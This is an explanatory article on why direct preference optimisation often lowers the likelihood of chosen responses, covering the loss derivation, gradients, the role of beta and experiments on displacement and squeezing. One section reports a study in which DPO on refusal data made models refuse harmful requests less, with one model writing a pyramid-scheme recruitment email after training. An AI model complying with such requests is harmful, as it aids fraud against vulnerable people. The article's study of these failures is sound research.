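# Preserving likelihood during direct preference optimisation: KL penalties, likelihood terms and limits on the reward difference

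## What direct preference optimisation rewards, and why likelihood can fall

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

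DPO became popular within months. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Lambert still thinks most practitioners should start with these methods, but concedes that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better.

Direct preference optimisation often makes the chosen response less probable during training, even though developers want more of it. The training loss keeps improving because the rejected response loses probability faster still. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Lambert, who calls it preference displacement, judged in September 2026 that nobody knows its practical impact well. The loss itself is a large part of the cause.

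### Comparisons, rewards and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. That number is tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A 100-token response with a log-probability of −100 averages −1 per token, or a typical token probability of about 0.37.

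In a preference pair, y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Both answer the same prompt, which the formulas leave out. DPO trains a model, π, and compares it with a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of π from the start of training. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under π minus its log-probability under π_ref, so at the first step every log-ratio is zero.

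To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It gives every response a numerical reward r(y) and makes the probability of winning depend on the gap:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities, so comparisons give information only about the difference between rewards. This causes much of the trouble described later.

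RLHF fits r to the comparisons and then looks for the model that maximises

(average of r(y) over responses y sampled from π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term penalises moving away from the reference model. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses y sampled from π. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

### Deriving the loss

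DPO reaches its loss by solving this maximisation on paper. Both terms average over the same samples, so they combine into the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the task into minimising the average of

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β

Now define Z as the sum, over every possible response, of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by Z makes the following a proper probability distribution:

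π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With that definition, the quantity to minimise equals KL(π‖π_r) − log Z. The log Z term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best possible model for the reward r. The probability π_r gives each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward.

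Rafailov and colleagues then read the equation backwards, solving for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, since it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the trainable model π in place of π_r, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

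L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

A response's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio. The quantity inside σ is the reward difference, or margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Training needs four log-probabilities per pair and no samples from the model.

The derivation of the DPO loss discards two things. The first is how probable each response should be, which the equation determined exactly before Z cancelled. In the ideal solution, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is a kind of average reward over the reference model's answers, weighted towards the good ones. A chosen response that beat a dreadful alternative but is worse than what the reference model usually writes should therefore lose probability, so a fall in the chosen response's probability does not prove that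 anything went wrong. But the DPO loss does not contain Z, so its value for a pair can be the same whether the chosen response's probability is at the right level or far below it.

DPO also loses most of the KL penalty. In the RLHF objective, the penalty covers every response the model might produce, whereas the DPO loss is computed on only two responses per prompt. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a 100% win rate in the data corresponds to an infinite reward gap, which gives the rejected response zero probability for any finite beta. Most preference datasets hold only one or a few judgements per pair, so a response that 70% of judges would prefer usually appears in the data as one that always wins.

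### Four measurements

Claims that DPO "reduces likelihood" can refer to several quantities. The most direct are the log-probability of the chosen responses and the log-probability of the rejected responses, each averaged over a set of pairs. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the log-probability with its sign changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers by minimising their NLL. Several remedies for likelihood displacement add the NLL of the chosen response, multiplied by a coefficient alpha, to the DPO loss.

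Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. Perplexity on the chosen responses only restates their log-probability. Perplexity on unrelated text, such as encyclopaedia articles, is a check for wider damage to the model, but the DPO loss does not include it. Either perplexity can rise while the other stays the same.

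KL divergence from the reference model compares whole distributions, and it comes in two directions:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses sampled from π

KL(π_ref‖π) = average of log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] over responses sampled from π_ref

The first, often called reverse KL, is the penalty in the RLHF objective. It grows when the trained model frequently produces outputs that the reference model would rarely have produced. The second, forward KL, grows when the trained model has almost stopped producing outputs that were common from the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that minimising NLL on the chosen responses also minimises a forward KL. But the samples for this KL come from the distribution of chosen responses, so it measures distance from the data and is a poor measure of distance from the reference model.

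*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) argues that the chosen log-probability should be expected to fall. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log-ratio is by definition −KL(π_ref‖π), the negative of the forward KL divergence. That divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so the average must fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO, which makes those responses resemble its samples, so their log-ratios should fall too. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on a dataset of Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined if supervised fine-tuning came first. Without that step, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

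The identity is correct and explains why a modest fall is normal. But it holds for any training method that changes the model, and it gives only the sign of the average change, so it is as compatible with a fall of fifty units as with a fall of half a unit. It also depends on the fine-tuned reference model matching the distribution of chosen responses, which a real model does only roughly.

### One pair, worked through

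Suppose beta is 0.1, a common setting, and both responses are 100 tokens long. Under the reference model, the chosen response has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110. After training, the chosen response falls to −120 and the rejected one to −180. The table compares this with a second outcome, in which the chosen response gains probability.

| | Start | Chosen falls | Chosen rises |
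|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −100 | −120 | −90 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −110 | −180 | −150 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | −20 | +10 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −70 | −40 |
| Reward difference | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Perplexity of the chosen response | 2.72 | 3.32 | 2.46 |

In the first outcome the implicit rewards are −2 and −7, a difference of 5. The loss has dropped by 99%, and a training dashboard would show a healthy margin, but the chosen response has become about 485 million times less probable (e^20). Spread over 100 tokens, this lowers the typical token probability only from 0.37 to 0.30. The second outcome has exactly the same loss, so the loss alone does not favour either outcome.

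The table covers a single preference pair, which isn't enough to calculate KL divergence or perplexity on unrelated text. KL divergence in either direction requires samples from a model, and the perplexity calculation requires the unrelated text itself.

The first pattern occurs in real training runs. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which had already been extensively instruction-tuned, using the popular preference dataset UltraFeedback. The margin rose, as did the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward, but the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell significantly.

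### Three responses, one of them bad

If the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how bad the result can be, using a small example with no prompt, three possible responses and a single comparison, in which response a beat response b.

| Response | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
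| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| A solution for DPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the reference model gives a and b equal probability, the DPO loss simplifies to log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b has zero probability and a has any probability above zero. A policy that splits its probability equally between a and c, the worst response, therefore has the same loss as one that always produces a. Its average true reward is only 0.5, compared with 0.675 under the reference model.

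With the true rewards and a beta of 0.1, the solution to the KL-regularised objective from which DPO is derived assigns 99.3% of the probability to a and about 0.001% to c. The DPO solution in the table is instead optimal for a different reward function, one that scores c about 0.15 above a. No comparison in the data involves c, so nothing contradicts that reward function.

Measuring KL would also do little to reveal the problem, since KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.86 for the bad solution and 0.80 for the model that always answers a. Forward KL is infinite for both, because both give zero probability to a response that the reference model gave 45% of the time.

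The idea for the example came from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who used it in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* to compare DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. They proved that any model obtainable by fitting a reward model and running PPO also minimises the DPO loss on the same data, but that some models that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained with PPO. In their version, the reference model gives the third response no probability, yet the DPO loss can still be at its minimum when the trained model gives that response a probability of 90%. PPO cannot give it any probability, because its solution multiplies the reference probability, which is zero. That protection weakens once the reference model gives the bad response some probability, as in the version of Liu and colleagues. A reward model that happened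 to score c as highly as a, and b far lower, would lead PPO to leave c with a probability of 18%.

Fisch and colleagues extended the point to whole datasets. If each response has its own free parameter and no response appears in two pairs, a model minimises the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a nonzero probability. Such a model can put nearly all its probability on responses absent from the training set.

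Cho and colleagues give another reason to expect the loss to fall mainly through the rejected response's probability. Halving that probability lowers the loss by exactly as much as doubling the chosen response's, but a probability of 0.5 can double only once, while a small probability can halve indefinitely. In the three-response example with beta at 0.1, the loss is still 0.43 when a is 0.5 and b is 0.001. Although b is already negligible in practice, most of the original loss remains, and reducing b further keeps lowering it.

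The argument so far shows that the loss permits bad models, but it does not show that training finds them. In the three-response example, training would not find them if each response had its own adjustable score and training used plain gradient descent. The score of a would rise, the score of b would fall by the same amount, and the score of c would not change, so c would lose probability and the probability of a would end up near 1. How training can go wrong depends on the gradient and on the parameters that responses share.

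### The gradient

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. It follows from the chain rule: the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the reward difference m is −σ(−m), and the gradient of m is β times the bracket. The bracket is a direction in parameter space. The factors in front of it are a positive number, largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

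A gradient descent step adds a multiple of ∇log π(y_w) to the parameters and subtracts a multiple of ∇log π(y_l). Lambert reports that the probabilities of both responses often fall, although earlier in the same chapter he describes the two terms as making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes their effect this way.

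The conclusion would hold if the two terms acted on separate parameters. They act on the same ones, and subtracting ∇log π(y_l) can lower the chosen response by more than adding ∇log π(y_w) raises it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Write g_w and g_l for the two gradients. To a first approximation, one small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

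chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The inner product g_w·g_l measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is smaller than both squared lengths, the likelihood of the chosen response rises and that of the rejected one falls, as intended. If it is larger than ‖g_w‖² but smaller than ‖g_l‖², both likelihoods fall. If it is larger than ‖g_l‖² but smaller than ‖g_w‖², both rise, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe. The difference between the two changes is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin improves in all three cases.

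*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses models in which training multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and then renormalises. In a one-parameter example with the same three responses, the only feature is length, and b scores 0, a scores 1 and c, a rambling answer, scores 2. The weight on length, v, starts at zero, and every training step raises it because a is preferred to b.

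The probability of a rises at first, from 0.45 to a peak of 0.51 at v = 0.75. But c gains faster than a throughout, because it is even longer. By v = 3 the probabilities are 0.18 for a, 0.01 for b and 0.81 for c, although the loss has fallen at every step. At v = 3, ‖g_w‖² is 0.64, g_w·g_l is 1.44 and ‖g_l‖² is 3.24, which is the case where a and b both fall. The model has learned from one comparison that longer is better, and nothing in the data shows how long is too long.

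Language models have billions of parameters and none that controls only length, but their responses share parameters in the same way. Yuan and colleagues show for simplified models that the inner product of the two gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. They also found that the rejected response's gradient is often the larger, as it must be for both likelihoods to fall. Their formula covers one pair and one small step of plain gradient descent. In real training, other pairs affect the same parameters and the usual optimisers rescale the step for each parameter separately, so the formula is better for explaining the tendency than for predicting a particular run. Experiments are needed to find out which responses gain the lost probability in an actual language model.

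Training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a probability does not give the size of an update. Cho and colleagues take this derivative for the rejected response and get β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) / π(y_l), which grows without limit as π(y_l) approaches zero. They conclude that the updates become unbounded, but this does not follow. The gradient of π(y_l) with respect to the parameters equals π(y_l) times the gradient of its logarithm, so the two factors of π(y_l) cancel and ∇L contains no division by π(y_l). The imbalance between halving and doubling remains after this correction.

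### What beta can and cannot control

Liu and colleagues argue that raising beta cannot stop the chosen response's likelihood from falling, even though beta began as the weight on a KL penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point. In the gradient for a pair, beta appears in front of the bracket and inside σ, and in both places it affects only the size of the step. The direction, ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l), does not depend on beta. If moving in that direction lowers the likelihood of the chosen response, changing beta only changes how fast it falls. Adding a likelihood term changes the direction, because it adds a multiple of ∇log π(y_w) to the step. Fisch and colleagues similarly argue that beta can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends up.

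Lambert instead describes beta as the parameter that explicitly sets the KL divergence, and says that DPO optimises towards the exact solution beta defines. These accounts conflict, but each is right under some conditions.

For a single pair, beta changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. The same is true for a batch at the first step, because every pair then has a reward difference of zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so all pairs count equally and beta only scales their sum. After that, the reward differences vary between pairs. Let d be the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected log-ratio. Each pair's gradient is weighted by β · σ(−βd), so beta now also changes how much one pair counts relative to another.

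| Beta | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 50 | d at which σ(−βd) falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0038 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00067 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 9 |

With beta at 0.1, a pair that the model has not yet separated (d = 0) counts 75 times as much as a pair at d = 50, compared with only 1.3 times as much with beta at 0.01. Changing beta therefore changes the direction of the gradient summed over a batch, even though the direction of each pair's gradient stays the same. These relative weights matter more because Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides its steps by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels a constant factor in front of the whole gradient but preserves the relative weights.

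The last column shows the other effect, which is that a pair keeps its influence for longer when beta is small. A pair loses most of its influence once βd is around 4.6, which takes a log-ratio difference of about 9 at a beta of 0.5 and 460 at a beta of 0.01. In a run of ordinary length with a small beta, a pair can keep affecting the model long after its influence would have faded with a larger beta. At d = 50, the push with beta at 0.01 is more than five times the push with beta at 0.1, although it started at a tenth of the strength. The result of Fisch and colleagues concerns where training would end if it went on forever, but developers stop after one or a few passes over the data, when beta has usually made a real difference to how far the model has moved.

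Beta can also determine the value of d at which the loss is lowest, provided that the data contain disagreement. If judges prefer y_w to y_l three times out of four, and the dataset records every vote, the loss is lowest where σ(βd) = 0.75. That gives d = 11 at a beta of 0.1 and d = 110 at a beta of 0.01. In this case beta limits the movement, much as Lambert describes. However, typical datasets record only one vote per pair, which doesn't capture disagreement between judges.

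Even in this favourable case, the limit applies only to d. A difference of 11 can come from the chosen response's log-probability rising by 5 and the rejected one's falling by 6, or from the two falling by 30 and 41 respectively. The loss is the same in both cases at every value of beta. Limiting d does not limit KL divergence either, because KL divergence depends on many responses besides these two. Liu and colleagues judge the KL regularisation built into DPO too weak to prevent overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a better score on the objective makes the model worse.

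## Single-token and refusal experiments: where the lost probability goes

When a chosen response loses probability, the harm depends on which responses gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this loss likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, published at ICLR 2025, and distinguished two kinds. Displacement is benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic when they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

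### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, competition between many training pairs, long responses, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. To rule out most of these causes, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt whose chosen and rejected answers were one token each.

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with. The base models were pretrained-only versions of OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Razin and colleagues first gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly selected prompt, with beta at 0.1. They did ten runs for each pair of answers, each with a different prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some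 step. At least five runs remained in every case.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Its net change by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | not a leading gainer |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | not a leading gainer |
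| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

Each fall is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so it need not begin at the first step. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" started at about 0.09, climbed to 0.96 within a few steps and then sank to 0.27, still three times its starting value. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more probable at the end of training than at the start. The falls are still informative because the loss improved at every step, even while the chosen token was losing most of its probability.

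When "Yes" lost probability in Llama-3-8B, almost all of it went to lowercase "yes" and to versions of the word with a leading space, which are separate tokens. This shift is benign, since a user would hardly notice it.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" initially gave a worse result, with the probability of "Yes" rising by an average of 0.40 after five steps. "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight surviving runs. This displacement was catastrophic, because both responses in the training pair expressed disagreement and the model had become much more likely to agree. By step 25 the displacement was benign, as the tokens " no" and " No", each with a leading space, had gained 0.99 between them, which left almost nothing for "Yes".

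The evidence for the catastrophic case is weaker in the other models. With Gemma-2B and the same pair of answers, "Yeah" was among the tokens that gained most in only one run of ten, and "yes" in two, where it rose by less than half a percentage point. With Llama-3-8B and "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens "No", "Never" and "Maybe" each rose noticeably in one run of five. Without supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the chosen token still fell by between 0.10 and 0.99 at some point in training, and in Gemma-2B the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 after five steps of preferring "No" over "Never". Displacement can therefore happen without fine-tuning on the chosen responses, though that fine-tuning may contribute to it, as *From r to Q* argued.

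### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

To compute next-token probabilities, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding u_z, and the inner product u_z·h is the token's score. The model then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities.

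Razin and colleagues simplify training by treating every hidden embedding h as a parameter that gradient descent can adjust directly. For one pair of single-token answers, DPO moves h in the direction u_w − u_l, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The score of any other token z changes in proportion to u_z·(u_w − u_l), so even a token that appears nowhere in the training data has its score rise if its unembedding points the same way as that difference.

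An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how this can favour "Yes". The first number measures how negative a word is, and the second measures how ordinary it is. "No" is less negative and more ordinary than "Never", and subtracting the embedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives (−1, 1). The table shows the effect of moving h one unit in that direction while the unembeddings stay fixed.

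| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

"No" was twice as probable as "Never" before the step and is about 15 times as probable afterwards, so the loss is much lower. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". The subtraction mostly cancelled the negativity that "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder pointed towards "Yes".

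In the full analysis, the downward push on the chosen token grows with

u_w·u_l + Σ π(z) · u_z·(u_w − u_l)

where the sum runs over all tokens other than the two in the pair. The first term is the overlap between the chosen and rejected unembeddings. The sum adds the pull of other tokens, with the probable ones counting most. Training also adjusts the unembeddings themselves, which raises the chosen token's score, so the token loses probability only when the overlaps outweigh that gain.

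Real unembeddings resemble the example. Razin and colleagues split u_w − u_l into a part along u_w and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs in the experiment. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the other 0.16, yet "No" still gained 0.84 by the end of training. The theory describes the direction of change at one instant, and its quantities shift during training, so it explains how "Yes" can gain but does not predict when it will.

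### From single tokens to whole responses

A response of 200 tokens has 200 hidden embeddings, one for the text before each token. The theory for longer responses adds the inner product of every hidden embedding in the chosen response with every one in the rejected response, and with every other one in the chosen response. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token predictions at the two positions. Over 69% of these coefficients turned out to be positive on average, across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues simplified by setting them all to 1, which gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

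CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means that this model's embeddings of the two responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

The formula has the same form as the gradient condition of Yuan and colleagues, with the sign reversed and sums of hidden embeddings in place of the two gradients, so it needs only one forward pass through the data. But it relies on the assumption about the coefficients, which is wrong for nearly a third of them.

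Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset of human preferences. They ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They then ran DPO separately on each subset, three times per model. On UltraFeedback, for the models tested, the chosen responses' log-probability always fell further on subsets with higher scores. It rose on the lowest-scoring subsets.

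Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it. When Razin and colleagues sorted the data by edit distance instead, the chosen log-probability rose for almost every subset, and the few falls were minor. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings was no better a predictor. The number of words two responses share does not determine how close they are for the model.

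The score also depends on response length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score and a long chosen response adds many negative ones. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B matched a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token reply that contained a heading and no recipe. Length alone might explain some of the score's success, and the two rival predictors did not include a simple difference in length. The runs were also short, with only 16 updates (512 pairs in batches of 32).

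### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The refusal experiment applies DPO to a realistic safety task, training models to refuse harmful requests more often. Razin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two instruction-tuned models that already refused most such requests. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, with 85% for training and the rest for testing.

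For each prompt, the model being trained generated two responses, and a separate judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, a general-purpose reward model determined which was preferred. Because the starting models were already fairly cautious, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most of the data therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" over "Never".

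One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell similarly. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards. The data did not reward compliance over refusal, and the training had no competing goal such as helpfulness.

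The high learning rate probably made the damage worse. Of five rates, Razin and colleagues picked the largest that still lowered the loss over the epoch, which was 50 times the rate in their other experiments. But this selection rule is not unusual, and a developer who followed it would have seen the loss fall as expected.

They then compared three remedies. One added an NLL term, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response. Another replaced the data with "gold" pairs of responses from a variety of other models, in which people had labelled one response a refusal and the other not. The last kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This version of the score averages the hidden embeddings instead of summing them, so that it does not favour pairs just because their chosen responses are long.

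| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the NLL term |

The NLL term prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusals further. But the chosen responses lost a great deal of likelihood after filtering, while the NLL term made them more probable than before. If preserving the chosen response's likelihood were what protected the model, the NLL term should have produced more refusals than filtering did. With the filtered data, the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, which is benign displacement. The chosen log-probability is a useful warning sign, but it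 can fall both when a model shifts to other refusals and when it stops refusing.

Filtering by CHES score worked by selecting mostly pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. These pairs tended to have low scores, while pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high ones. Training on only the two-refusal pairs lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs, and so did training on only the two-non-refusal pairs. A developer could select many of the same pairs without embeddings by keeping those with one refusal and one non-refusal. The published comparison does not include this simpler filter, so it is hard to tell how much CHES adds on this task. CHES is more useful on general preference data, where no label shows that two responses are of the same type.

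The method also keeps only 5% of the training set, or about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked too, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Razin and colleagues did not check whether the filtered models remained helpful, or whether filtering improves ordinary instruction following. They do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common. DPO has improved many models, and most displacement may be harmless where many different answers are acceptable. Displacement is riskier in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct and the lost probability nearly always moves to a wrong one.

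### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024; ICLR 2025), Ren and Sutherland attribute falling likelihood to the push against the rejected response, whether or not that response resembles the chosen one. They call this the squeezing effect.

When training lowers the probability of one token and the hidden embedding stays fixed, the gradient reduces that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. For example, suppose the most probable token has probability 0.80, the chosen token 0.15, a third token 0.04 and the rejected token 0.01. One large step against the rejected token raises the most probable token to 0.89 and lowers the chosen token to 0.09. Because the rejected token started at only 0.01, most of that increase came from the other two tokens, which the step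 was not meant to suppress.

The result depends on the rejected token's initial probability. If the favourite starts at 0.40 and the rejected token at 0.41, the same step raises the chosen token from 0.15 to 0.17. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect the most trouble from off-policy data (responses from other models or people), since the model being trained may assign low probability to both the chosen and the rejected response. On-policy responses (those from the model itself) should be safer.

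They tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probability fell for the chosen response, the rejected response, rephrasings of both, and every other response they tracked. To find where the probability went, they looked at the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, which confirms that the model was becoming more certain of its top choices. This does not identify a response that gained probability, because each token is predicted from the chosen response's text up to that point, and the tokens need not form a sensible sentence together.

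Their counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before running DPO. The rejected responses then start out more probable, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the model with this extra training was slightly worse than the one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude 3 as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. By the sixth epoch, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

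Ren and Sutherland consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues, who are less sure. Razin and colleagues have a proof that, for a pair of single-token answers with a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen token can never lose probability under DPO. This is because DPO pushes the chosen token up while pushing the rejected one down. The upward push lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability, which exactly cancels the boost from the downward push. In the first four-token example, both pushes together raise the chosen token from 0.15 to 0.33 and lower the favourite from 0.80 to 0.64.

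The cancellation is exact only when both pushes happen in the same context. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected texts diverge after the first few tokens, so the two pushes act on different hidden embeddings and squeezing can remain. The proof shows that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, but it may still occur in ordinary DPO.

The refusal experiment is better evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Its original data were on-policy, which should have kept squeezing mild, but the chosen responses lost far more likelihood than in any of the other three conditions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gold data were off-policy, and the chosen responses gained likelihood. Both results fit the similarity account and contradict the on-policy rule. The gold runs also used a learning rate five times lower, but I would not expect that to turn a large fall into a large rise.

 

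### Similar pairs or unlikely rejections

Later work has mostly adopted one of the two accounts, and the choice matters because they imply that different data are unreliable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) follows the similarity account and treats pairs that look alike to the model as noisy. It uses these pairs as rough hints about which direction is better, rather than discarding them as a CHES filter would or training on them through a DPO-style loss.

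*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes squeezing to nearly the opposite kind of pair, in which the rejected response is an "easy negative" that the model already separates well from the chosen one. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but often not small enough to make the gradient from the rejected response negligible. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly describes lowering the probability of rejected responses as useful in general and harmful mainly once they are already very improbable.

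Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treat squeezing and displacement as two names for one phenomenon. They attribute it to the push against the rejected response, which makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Their remedy counteracts that growth by computing each gradient at slightly shifted weights. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident response from becoming more likely. The experiments support the remedy more than the explanation, because the theory holds the hidden embeddings fixed and analyses the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses separately, which leaves it open to the same proof by Razin and colleagues.

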